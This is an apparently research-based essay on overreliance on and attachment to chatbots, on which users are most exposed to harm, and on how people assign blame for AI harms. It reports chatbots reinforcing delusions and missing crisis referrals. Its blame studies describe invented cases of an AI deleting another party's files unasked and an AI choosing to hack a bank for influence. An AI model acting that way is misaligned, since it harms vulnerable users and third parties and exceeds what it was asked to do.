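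Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

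In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to control whether the AI got a puzzle right. When its reasoning was faulty, people accepted it 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Incentives raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. So some people could spot the errors when they had a reason to look, but even then, people didn't reject most of the faulty advice.

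Logic puzzles are not much like everyday chatbot use, and Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The researchers varied the AI's accuracy, not people's beliefs about it, so the results can't show that people who regard it as a tool defer to it more than others do. But participants deferred heavily on a task that has nothing to do with friendship. This fits the video experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which presenting language models as tools did not make people rely on them less.

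Knowing that advice comes from an AI may make people more likely to defer to it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which this knowledge alone could lead people to rely too much on the advice in risky decisions, even when the advice conflicted with their own interests.

Some of the clearest examples outside the laboratory involve lawyers. Judges have disciplined a growing number of them for filing AI-generated documents without vetting them. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had strong reasons to check, since a client's murder conviction was at stake. Drafting a legal document is a practical use of a chatbot, but we can't infer from the fine what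 the lawyer believed about ChatGPT.

In April 2026 a federal appeals court wrote in *United States v. Farris*, quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, that lawyers' duty to verify their citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". The court treated a tool as something a professional must take responsibility for, but an ordinary user may take the word to mean something that can be left to do its job, because most household tools either work or are obviously broken. A chatbot's wrong answers look just like its right ones, so thinking of it as a tool would make people more careful only if they also expected it to fail often without any sign of trouble.

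### From practical help to confiding

Someone who starts out seeing a chatbot as a tool may not keep seeing it that way. Shi and colleagues argue that people often "stumble" into emotional support while doing something else. For example, a worker who isn't looking for emotional support asks a chatbot to help with a tense email to a colleague. The worker has to explain what happened to get a useful draft, and vents some frustration while doing so. The chatbot writes the email and adds that anyone would be frustrated. The worker finds this comforting, and after the next argument goes straight to the chatbot with no email to write.

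Other practical requests can also become personal. Asking for help with an apology may bring up guilt about a fight, and preparing questions for a doctor may bring up fear. Chatbots are also available late at night or just after a quarrel, when friends may be asleep or part of the problem. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, which begins with a shared task and becomes personal later. They also think that a good experience changes what people believe a chatbot can do, which makes them more likely to confide in it again. If so, people begin to confide in the chatbot before their beliefs about it change, and advice to think of it as a tool would have seemed unnecessary at the start.

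Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, heard many such stories from 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. The researchers held interviews and focus groups over six months, and eight participants kept diaries for four weeks. Most participants started with practical tasks, such as work or school assignments, and moved on to relationship advice, venting or even diagnosing themselves. Many did not notice the change. One could not remember how it began and noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, has described a similarly gradual change in his conversations with ChatGPT.

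All 18 participants were already using chatbots for emotional support when they joined the study. Their accounts can show how people who use a chatbot for homework or spreadsheets end up confiding in it, but not how common this is.

The trial by MIT and OpenAI provides some evidence about more ordinary users. Among participants who could discuss whatever they liked, preference for talking to a human about personal matters fell by 5.4% over the month, and preference for an AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed in the group assigned non-personal topics, so practical use may have little effect on where people turn for support as long as it stays practical. But the researchers chose those topics, and ordinary users can start discussing personal matters at any time.

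Changes to the product may also encourage drift. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of a large Reddit forum, found that posts about emotional engagement began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If the new model caused the rise, it changed how people used ChatGPT regardless of what they had believed about it before. The timing is only suggestive, though, and people may have been confiding in chatbots for a while before posting about it.

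### How often attachments begin by accident

The best available figures on how relationships with chatbots begin come from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people in such relationships. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 of its top-ranked posts. Only 16.7% of the posts explained how the relationship began: 10.2% described an unintended start and 6.5% a deliberate one. The most common unintended route was using a chatbot to get work done (6.6% of all posts).

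Among people whose posts gave an origin, about six in ten said the relationship began by accident, and four in ten said it grew out of practical use. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", which overstates the finding, since nearly 40% of the stated origins were intentional.

Even these proportions are uncertain. A second language model's classifications matched the first's only moderately well. The forum also attracts ChatGPT users, while people who chose a dedicated companion such as Replika have their own forums, so people who set out to find a companion are probably underrepresented. And members have a reason to stress that they weren't looking for love, because outsiders often assume they are desperate. One member introduced a companion by explaining that they had started with creative projects and poetry.

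The figures also come from looking back at people who had already become attached. To learn how risky practical use is, researchers would need to follow a large group of new users who want help with work or homework and count how many become attached. So many people use chatbots for practical tasks that even if only a tiny proportion of them became attached, they could account for most attachments.

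### Attachment without illusions

Many people drifted even though they never forgot that they were talking to software. One of Vecchione's participants had a romantic relationship with a persona he had created. He called her "a robot that was programmed to respond" but said that his heart rate still went up when he talked to her. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI regularly questioned a companion called Wren about the code and probabilities behind its answers, and said that this made their feelings stronger.

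These two users are unusually devoted, and the same knowledge may put other people off before they get attached. A study of attached users would probably not include those people. Still, the two accounts show that a fairly accurate idea of what a chatbot is does not reliably prevent attachment.

### The objection from shame

Telling people that a chatbot is "only a tool" could itself do harm. Some of Vecchione's participants had turned to chatbots because they were ashamed of needing help or did not want to burden their friends. Others could not afford therapy. If a relative or doctor replies that it is only software, the user may feel foolish and stop mentioning the chatbot, and then nobody can notice if things go wrong.

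Many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI already hide their relationships from family and friends. One wrote that this "makes me feel distant from my own life at times". Another told people who harass members that bullying isolated people does not make them less isolated. Some members also say they benefit. One with borderline personality disorder found that talking to a companion was restful and left more energy for human friends. About a quarter of the posts described a clear overall benefit and 3% described overall harm, but people who had been badly hurt would probably not stay in such a community.

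A chatbot that presents itself strictly as a tool can also hurt people. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who had expressed strong emotion to a chatbot and encountered a safety restriction: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people."

They reply that they don't deny that chatbots can comfort people, but object to companies designing or marketing them as substitutes for human relationships and care. Companies can act on that argument without anyone lecturing a distressed user. The objection they are answering also relies mostly on accounts of ridicule and fear of judgment, which are weak evidence of how people would take a calm explanation from someone they trust.

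Vecchione and colleagues go further and doubt that users lack information. Their participants knew that the chatbot was not human, and many recognised the risks of dependence and flattery. They kept using it because the alternatives were too expensive, unavailable or embarrassing. They would learn nothing new from the reminders that some laws require. Changes to the product might help more, such as letting conversations come to a natural end and having the chatbot sometimes disagree with users. One participant wished the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more".

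Shi and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a notice that appears when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. Unlike a general reminder, it would alert users to a change they may not have noticed. A badly timed notice could feel like the rejection that the upset user described.

### Which harms the belief could reduce

Regarding a chatbot as a tool should help most where the harm depends on believing that it has a life of its own. Thongbue Wongbandue, for example, would probably not have packed a bag to visit a chatbot he regarded as a tool. People who feel guilty about leaving a companion chatbot that claims to need them might also find it easier to stop using it. The evidence is indirect, since none of the trials described so far persuaded lonely or distressed users that a chatbot is a tool and then followed what happened to them.

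Regarding a chatbot as a tool offers much less protection against becoming dependent on it for practical help. A user with ADHD, quoted in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), relied on ChatGPT to gather scattered thoughts and explain them to other people. The user admitted being dependent on it and defended this as a relief after years of managing without help. Such a user could think of ChatGPT purely as a tool and still struggle if an update made it worse at these tasks.

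Regarding a chatbot as a tool does not make its answers more accurate or less flattering. A user who asks a "tool" whether colleagues are plotting may get the same agreeable reply as one who asks a "friend", and may trust that reply more because a tool seems to have no reason to flatter. Maurich Novelli and colleagues themselves accept that harmful feedback loops can begin with purely functional use, such as a request for technical support.

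## Which users are most exposed to harm

The same belief about a chatbot can be harmless in one person and dangerous in another. An accountant and a suicidal teenager might both think a chatbot always knows the answer, but a bad answer puts the teenager in far more danger.

### Working out exposure

To compare groups of users, we need to know how common the belief is, how often people who hold it rely on the chatbot in a dangerous moment, how often the chatbot then fails, and how badly the person gets hurt. The chatbot fails when its reply makes harm more likely, for example by agreeing with a delusion or leaving out a crisis line that the user needs.

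In a hypothetical example, two groups of 10,000 people use a chatbot that fails 2% of the time when someone relies on it in a crisis.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the belief | 3,000 (30% of the group) | 1,000 (10% of the group) |
| Hold it and rely on the chatbot in a crisis | 300 (10% of believers) | 500 (50% of believers) |
| Get a failed reply | 6 (2% of those relying on it) | 10 (2% of those relying on it) |

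Group B has more failures, although only a third as many of its members hold the belief. Someone who surveyed only beliefs would have expected the opposite. Counting only serious injuries could reverse the order again. If half of Group A's failures caused a serious injury but only one in ten of Group B's did, Group A would have three serious injuries and Group B one.

The calculation leaves out people who rely on the chatbot without holding the belief. If 5% of the other 9,000 people in Group B also relied on it in a crisis, those 450 people would get 9 failed replies, almost as many as the believers. The calculation also uses the same failure rate for everyone, which is probably wrong.

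*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) mapped 119 articles. In the largest share of the empirical work on using chatbots for mental health support, researchers wrote messages from imaginary patients and graded the replies. Such tests help estimate how often a chatbot fails, but not how badly anyone gets hurt, because a real user might ignore a bad reply. Diel and colleagues found no research establishing how such replies affect users' mental health.

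### Why lawsuits and news stories can't give rates

Lawsuits and news stories describe people who came to harm, but not the similar people who used the same chatbot and were fine. Suppose 15 of 20 lawsuits concerned men under 30. Young men might be unusually vulnerable, or they might make up three-quarters of heavy users, or their parents might be more likely to search their phones and call a lawyer.

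Journalists also look for striking cases. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports on ChatGPT users who described their own delusions. A reporter could find several such people whether they were one in a thousand users or one in a million. Cases can also go unreported because some families never see the conversations and some people are too embarrassed to talk about them.

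Individual cases are still useful for showing that a particular failure can happen and how. The companies that run chatbots are the best sources for the number of people at risk, because they can see all their users' conversations.

### Company figures on users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one of these categories.

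These percentages are tiny, but by September 2026 OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the 2025 rates, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rates may well have changed since then, along with the models and their users.

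The figures count people who seemed to be in crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Any service with a billion users will have many who are mentally ill or suicidal, whatever the service does.

OpenAI also warns that rare conditions are hard to count. As an invented example, suppose that 5 in every 10,000 users are in crisis, and that the detection software catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 14 people, about 10 of whom are not in crisis. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Software can also miss people who hide their distress.

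*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with a chatbot and counted conversations instead of people. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In 0.076%, the exchange had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and in 0.048% there was evidence that some distortion had occurred. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day. We can't convert these figures into a number of people, because one troubled user may start dozens of conversations.

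### People with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts

A chatbot that agrees too readily can confirm a delusion, which is a reason for special concern about psychosis, but there is little direct evidence. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles that focused on psychosis, and six of them were conceptual.

Yeung and colleagues simulated users who became more and more delusional and measured how different chatbots responded. The chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, and more so when the user hinted at a delusion than when the user stated it openly. A hint such as "Why does everyone stop talking when I walk in?" is harder to recognize as a delusion than "My colleagues are plotting against me". This could matter most early in an illness. Diel and colleagues cite research showing that people in a first episode of psychosis often ask a search engine about their experiences, and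 they may now ask a chatbot instead.

The test results for suicidal users are a little more reassuring. Chatbots typically give adequate safety information when someone asks about suicide. But in some tests they were inconsistent, and they rated severe cases as either more or less serious than mental health professionals did.

How often a chatbot fails these users can also change quickly. OpenAI tested its models on more than a thousand difficult conversations about mental health emergencies such as psychosis. According to its automatic grader, the updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released two months earlier. In a similar test on suicide and self-harm, the rate rose from 77% to 91%. The same person could therefore have been much safer in October than in August without changing their beliefs about chatbots.

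OpenAI chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so these scores don't measure how often the models reply well in everyday use. It is also difficult to decide what counts as a good reply. Clinicians who graded replies independently agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Minors

Most American teenagers say they have tried a chatbot, and three in ten say they use one daily, according to a Pew survey of 13- to 17-year-olds reported in Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*.

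Children's beliefs about chatbots are harder to determine. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state and asked whether they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), roughly two to four children in every classroom said yes. In a class of 25, that would be 8% to 16%. This suggests that children fairly commonly see chatbots as friends, though a bullied child might prefer a chatbot without thinking of it as a friend.

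Among teenagers, very heavy users probably face most of the risk, and a low average can hide a small number of them. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters report on OpenAI's figures, adds that fewer than 2% of teenagers on ChatGPT use it for more than three hours straight. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information or productivity in a given week, but a teenager who does homework with ChatGPT can also confide in it.

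OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway.

The clearest evidence about minors measures how often the chatbot fails. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. Raising the failure rate in the invented example from 2% to 25% would give Group A 75 failures instead of 6. This comparison is crude because testers write difficult prompts on purpose and a missed referral does not always lead to harm.

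The teen mode also depends on ChatGPT identifying the user as a teenager. When the testers registered accounts as adults, ChatGPT never switched them to the teen mode, even after a tester said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Teenagers who lie about their age when they sign up may therefore get none of the extra protection.

The institute and OpenAI disagree about alerts to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and triggered no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended too soon. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. If that is right, an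 alert may be least likely when a teenager raises suicide for the first time.

Other products may do better. When testers signalled a crisis to Claude, it offered crisis resources and kept addressing the crisis when they tried to change the subject, according to Common Sense Media (2026). So a minor's exposure to harm depends partly on which chatbot they use.

There is less evidence that a failure hurts minors more than adults. Diel and colleagues found one article arguing that children who prefer chatbots may not get the practice they need in dealing with people. The argument is plausible but theoretical. They also cite an analysis of forum posts by teenage Character.AI users who described losing sleep and falling behind at school. Teenagers who feel fine have less reason to write such posts, so the analysis may make these problems look more common than they are.

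### Older and cognitively impaired people

Evidence about older and cognitively impaired users comes mainly from individual cases. Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot, was 76 and had suffered a stroke. His impairment may have made him more likely to believe the chatbot was a real woman, more likely to act on that belief, and less able to get to a train safely in the dark.

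An older person could also be less exposed, for instance by never using a chatbot. If few older people use chatbots but those who do are at high risk, a survey of the whole age group would understate the risk to those users. Age is also a poor measure of impairment, since most 76-year-olds don't have difficulties comparable to Wongbandue's.

### Isolated people

People who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier. As with the Character.AI surveys, we can't tell whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. People may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, or become lonely because it takes the place of friends.

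Both may happen. Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, cited by Diel and colleagues, found links in both directions. Danish high school students who used chatbots for social support were lonelier and had less support from others. They said that loneliness or a bad mood often prompted them to use one.

Huang and colleagues surveyed the same 3,843 adolescents twice, which can help show the order of events. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A wish to escape from problems seemed to explain the link. This counts against the view that chatbots made these adolescents anxious or depressed. But the study did not measure loneliness, and something else could have caused both the early distress and the later dependence.

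Isolated people may be more exposed to harm, even if their loneliness came before their chatbot use. Someone with nobody else to talk to is more likely to rely on a chatbot in a crisis, and has nobody to point out a bad answer. Earlier research also suggests that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in nonhuman things. A company can protect lonely users without settling whether chatbots cause loneliness.

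Estimates of how many users are dependent on chatbots are uncertain. In one survey that Diel and colleagues cite, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. Researchers often measure dependence with questions adapted from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked these scales against clinical assessments. Some scales also don't separate reliance on a chatbot for work from emotional attachment to it. A scale that classes three-quarters of users as at least lightly dependent may be counting a lot of ordinary use.

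### People who know little about AI

In most of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who understood AI less were keener to use it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at an insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

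In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how far they would use a chatbot to write four assignments, from not at all (1) to submitting its text unchanged (5). Ten more correct answers on the test went with a rating about half a point lower. In another study, of 401 adults, those who knew less about AI tended to report using it more often in the previous six months.

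Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical. For example, if a program can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who doesn't know how it works may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe, while someone who knows that it matches patterns in data is less impressed. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, those who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge saw AI as more magical, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to have AI rather than a person do a task.

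The last study tested this explanation by giving different people different tasks. People who knew less about AI were again more willing to use it for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities. For tasks that didn't, such as ones that call for logic or computation, people who knew more were more willing. Comforting someone seems to need human qualities, so people who know little about AI may be especially willing to take emotional problems to a chatbot, though Tully and colleagues did not test this.

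People can also find AI magical without treating it as infallible. In another of the studies, the people who knew least about AI thought it less capable and feared it more than others did, so they were apparently drawn to it despite their doubts. None of the studies measured whether people followed bad advice or came to harm, or taught people about AI to see whether they changed. They are good evidence about who wants to use AI, but only indirect evidence about who relies on it in a crisis.

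### Knowledgeable users

People who understand AI well can still come to harm. The reversal in the last of those studies suggests that they may be more eager than others to give AI tasks where errors are easy to miss, such as calculations. Lawyers have filed quotations that AI invented, and some people who can explain how a language model works have fallen in love with one. Diel and colleagues also cite a study that linked dependence on chatbots to being male, majoring in a science, and exercising and sleeping regularly, which few people would see as signs of vulnerability.

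Capable people are also at risk of harm when they let a chatbot do mental work for them. Experiments suggest that people who do this perform worse on later tasks and remember less, and the evidence for this harm is the strongest in the review. The harm is much less serious than a delusion or a suicide, but it could affect far more people. The findings on critical thinking are mixed, and the experiments cover only a few kinds of work, such as writing essays.

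### Benefits to vulnerable users

The people most exposed to harm may also have the most to gain. In various surveys, between 24% and 49% of users said they used language models for mental health. In interviews, people with mental health problems expressed positive attitudes as well as worries about privacy and bad advice. Diel and colleagues excluded articles on benefits, so their long list of harms does not show that chatbots do vulnerable people more harm than good.

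Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed conversations in which people sought counselling, coaching or companionship. Users typically sounded more positive as a conversation went on, which the company took as a sign that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns. This is some evidence of relief, but users might also have sounded happier because the chatbot agreed with them. Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of counselling and coaching conversations. How someone sounds at the end of a chat is also weak evidence of how they feel a week later.

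Benefits can change what the exposure calculation implies. In Group B, 500 people relied on the chatbot in a crisis, and 10 of them got a reply that failed. Suppose 30 of the other 490 then called a crisis line they would not otherwise have called. Keeping everyone in the group away from the chatbot would prevent the 10 failures but also the 30 calls. Whether that would do more good than harm depends on how badly the 10 people were hurt, how much the calls helped, and whom the 500 would have turned to instead.

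## How people and mock jurors divide blame among chatbot, user and company

When a chatbot user is harmed, someone may have to decide how to divide the blame among the user, the company and perhaps the chatbot. Researchers study these decisions by describing invented cases to volunteers and asking who is to blame. Few of the cases resemble the ones that worry people most, such as a suicide after months of conversation, but the volunteers' answers show some of the reasoning people use.

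### The Path Model of Blame

In 2014 Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed the Path Model of Blame, in which people first ask whether someone contributed to a harm (causality) and, if so, whether that person meant to (intent). If the harm was deliberate, blame depends on the person's reasons. If it was accidental, blame depends on whether the person should have prevented it (obligation), for instance because of a promise or an earlier warning, and whether the person could have done so with reasonable effort (capacity).

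Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, applied the model to invented lawsuits about AI. In one, an electronics shop owner shares a web server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The neighbour asks an AI system to fix the restaurant's slow website, and the system frees space by deleting the shop's files, costing the shop owner $100,000.

All three parties contributed to this loss unintentionally, and all three could have prevented it. The shop owner could have backed up the files, the neighbour could have mentioned that the server held someone else's data, and the company could have required confirmation before its system deleted anything. But only the shop owner had an obligation to prevent the loss, having promised to manage the server properly. The model therefore predicts that the shop owner will get more blame than the neighbour or the company.

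Participants answered these questions for each party and then divided up the fault. When their answers ranked one party above another, they gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting how much fault each party received. When participants answered identically for two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. The ranking result may also be somewhat inflated, because answering the model's questions just before dividing the fault may have encouraged participants to reason as the model describes.

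### Seeing a mind in the machine

Psychologists have proposed that people blame a machine more when they perceive a mind in it, because questions about intent and obligation make more sense for something that seems able to plan and choose than for a tool such as a ladder. Some also suspect that people then blame the humans behind the machine less, which they call moral scapegoating.

In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) distinguishes between malfunction and immoral behavior in AI, and notes that the same error can look like either. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a supplement, someone who thinks of it as a tool may see a defective product, while someone who perceives a mind in it may see a reckless adviser.

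Earlier research on robots fits the idea that people blame a machine more when they think it has a mind. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. In another, people gave more blame and more credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

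In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested both ideas in three studies in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first, 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as showing violent videos to children, and divided the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company.

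People who perceived more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. For each extra point on a 7-point scale of perceived mind, people assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company. This is a correlation, so it could also arise if people who already wanted to blame the AI described it as more capable of making decisions.

To test for causation, Joo then varied how human the AI seemed in a second study of 163 people. They read about an AI that either put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. For some participants, the vaccine AI was described as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and whose favourite film was Star Wars. Participants who read a humanlike description like this saw somewhat more of a mind in the AI and rated it as more at fault than the other group did (3.03 against 2.36 out of 7). They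 also rated the programmer and the company as slightly more at fault, but these differences were not statistically significant.

In the third study, 101 participants assigned responsibility for an AI showing violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as "Tony", "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar", people gave it 10% of the responsibility instead of 6%, and the company 23% instead of 29%. Joo used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference in only one direction. Neither difference would have reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance with the more usual two-tailed tests.

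Blame on the company fell only in the two studies where the shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI meant less for someone else. It did not fall when participants could blame each party as much as they liked. This suggests that people who blame an AI do not necessarily think better of the company. However, American juries often have to assign percentages of fault that add up to 100%, so the company might still benefit in court.

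### Comparisons between people and machines

Other studies describe the same act by a person and by a machine, and compare how much people blame each. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reviews these studies and finds no consistent pattern. In some, people blamed AIs more than humans for self-driving car accidents and for failing to step in when doing so could have saved lives, possibly because people expect machines to be competent. In others, they blamed AIs less.

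In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 participants each. People blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task, but they assigned the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, added corporations to the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame for a human, a group and a robot in that study as relatively similar, while Carro and Lagnado write that people blamed the robot less.

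These comparisons are of limited use for chatbot cases, in which the user, the chatbot and the company have different roles. A juror has to decide how much blame each party deserves for its own part, not whether a human therapist would deserve more blame than a chatbot that gave the same advice.

### Who chose to do harm

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what a person and an AI each contributed to a crime. The cases were all fictional and involved bank hacking, not emotional harm. In most of them, a man called Henry Brown uses a widely available AI system, which hacks hundreds of accounts. British and American participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame the AI more without blaming Brown less.

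| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank, and it did | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not in the story |
| Brown asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not in the story |
| Brown mentioned wanting money, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not in the story |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank, and he did | 87.1 | 57.3 | Not in the story |
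| The AI asked for money, and Brown chose hacking | 93.9 | 25.9 | Not in the story |
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Brown asked for money, and the developer had not tested the AI properly | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Participants mainly blamed whoever chose the hacking. When Brown chose it, they blamed him more (86.7 against 47.4), and when he only asked the AI to "generate money quickly", they blamed the AI more (73.7 against 49.7). The story's wording may also have added to Brown's blame, because it called him "a malicious user" when he ordered the hacking but only "a user" when he did not.

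Making the AI even more independent had almost no effect on the blame ratings. In one version, Brown only told the AI about his political projects and his wish to raise money for a campaign. The AI decided for itself that money would increase its influence, and hacked the bank to get some. Brown had not asked for anything, but participants rated his blame at 49.4. Perhaps they thought he should have been more careful about what he told the AI, or perhaps some were reluctant to treat the only human in the story as nearly blameless.

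Swapping the roles showed that participants blamed humans more than AIs for the same conduct. An AI that chose to hack the bank got a blame rating of 73.7, while a man who chose to do so got 93.9. Brown was rated 86.7 for ordering the hack, and the AI 57.3 for giving the same order. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see humans as freer than AIs to refuse an instruction or depart from it.

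Participants also blamed the developer heavily, whether it had ignored a warning from its tests or had not tested properly. In the version where the AI chose hacking, adding a negligent developer reduced Brown's blame from 49.7 to 36.4, although the new story also said that he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame did not change significantly. So participants seem to have blamed the user less, but not the AI, once they could also blame a company. The developer was clearly careless in both stories, so we can't tell how people would judge one that had taken reasonable care.

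Even describing the AI in more detail reduced the user's blame. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, Brown's blame was 28.2 with the two parts listed separately and 49.7 when the story described a single AI. When Brown had ordered the hacking, the split did not clearly change his blame.

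If people reason similarly about chatbots, they may care a lot about who first suggested doing something dangerous. A user who asks a chatbot to approve a plan to stop taking medicine might get more blame than one who follows the chatbot's own suggestion to stop. But Brown wanted money, and the victims were the bank and its customers. People may judge someone quite differently if he is ill or in despair and hurts only himself.

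### A mock jury for AI lawsuits

Nguyen and colleagues gave participants a task closer to a real jury's. They recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. An action met the test if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm would not have happened without it, and an observer could have foreseen that kind of harm.

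Each participant then judged two of four lawsuits, in which a victim sued both an AI user and the company that offered the AI. Each victim had lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A scammer tricks a man into paying a ransom by playing a fake recording of his wife's voice. A fan of hers had made several such recordings, one of them with AI.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition damages his kidneys after following a friend's advice to fast, which the friend had added to a diet plan from an AI.
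- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for other users.
- **Data loss:** The AI deletes the electronics shop's files.

In the first round, participants could assign fault to the AI system as well as to the victim, the user and the company. Of the 190 who passed the researchers' attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants blamed the AI much more often when the company had contributed to the harm. They gave it some fault in 40% of judgments about the leaked manuscript and 37% about the data loss, but in only 10% about the weight-loss plan, where medical evidence cleared the AI's diet.

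Participants' comments show that they had different mental models of the AI. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and thought the company deserved no separate blame since it wasn't directly involved. Another, who treated the AI's conduct as something the company controlled, gave the AI a smaller share of the fault for the leaked manuscript because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

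### The weak link between perceived mind and blame

At the end of the study, participants rated the AI systems they used in daily life on agency (such as self-control) and experience (such as feeling pain). These ratings barely predicted how much fault they gave the AI. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and neither was reliably different from zero. In Joo's first study, the equivalent correlations were 0.36 and 0.39.

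This counts against a simple rule that people who anthropomorphise AI will blame it. Joo's explanation could still be right, because Joo asked about the mind of the AI that had done wrong, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems that participants used themselves. Someone might think that ChatGPT has no self-control but that the AI in the story had plenty, because it had decided on its own which files to delete.

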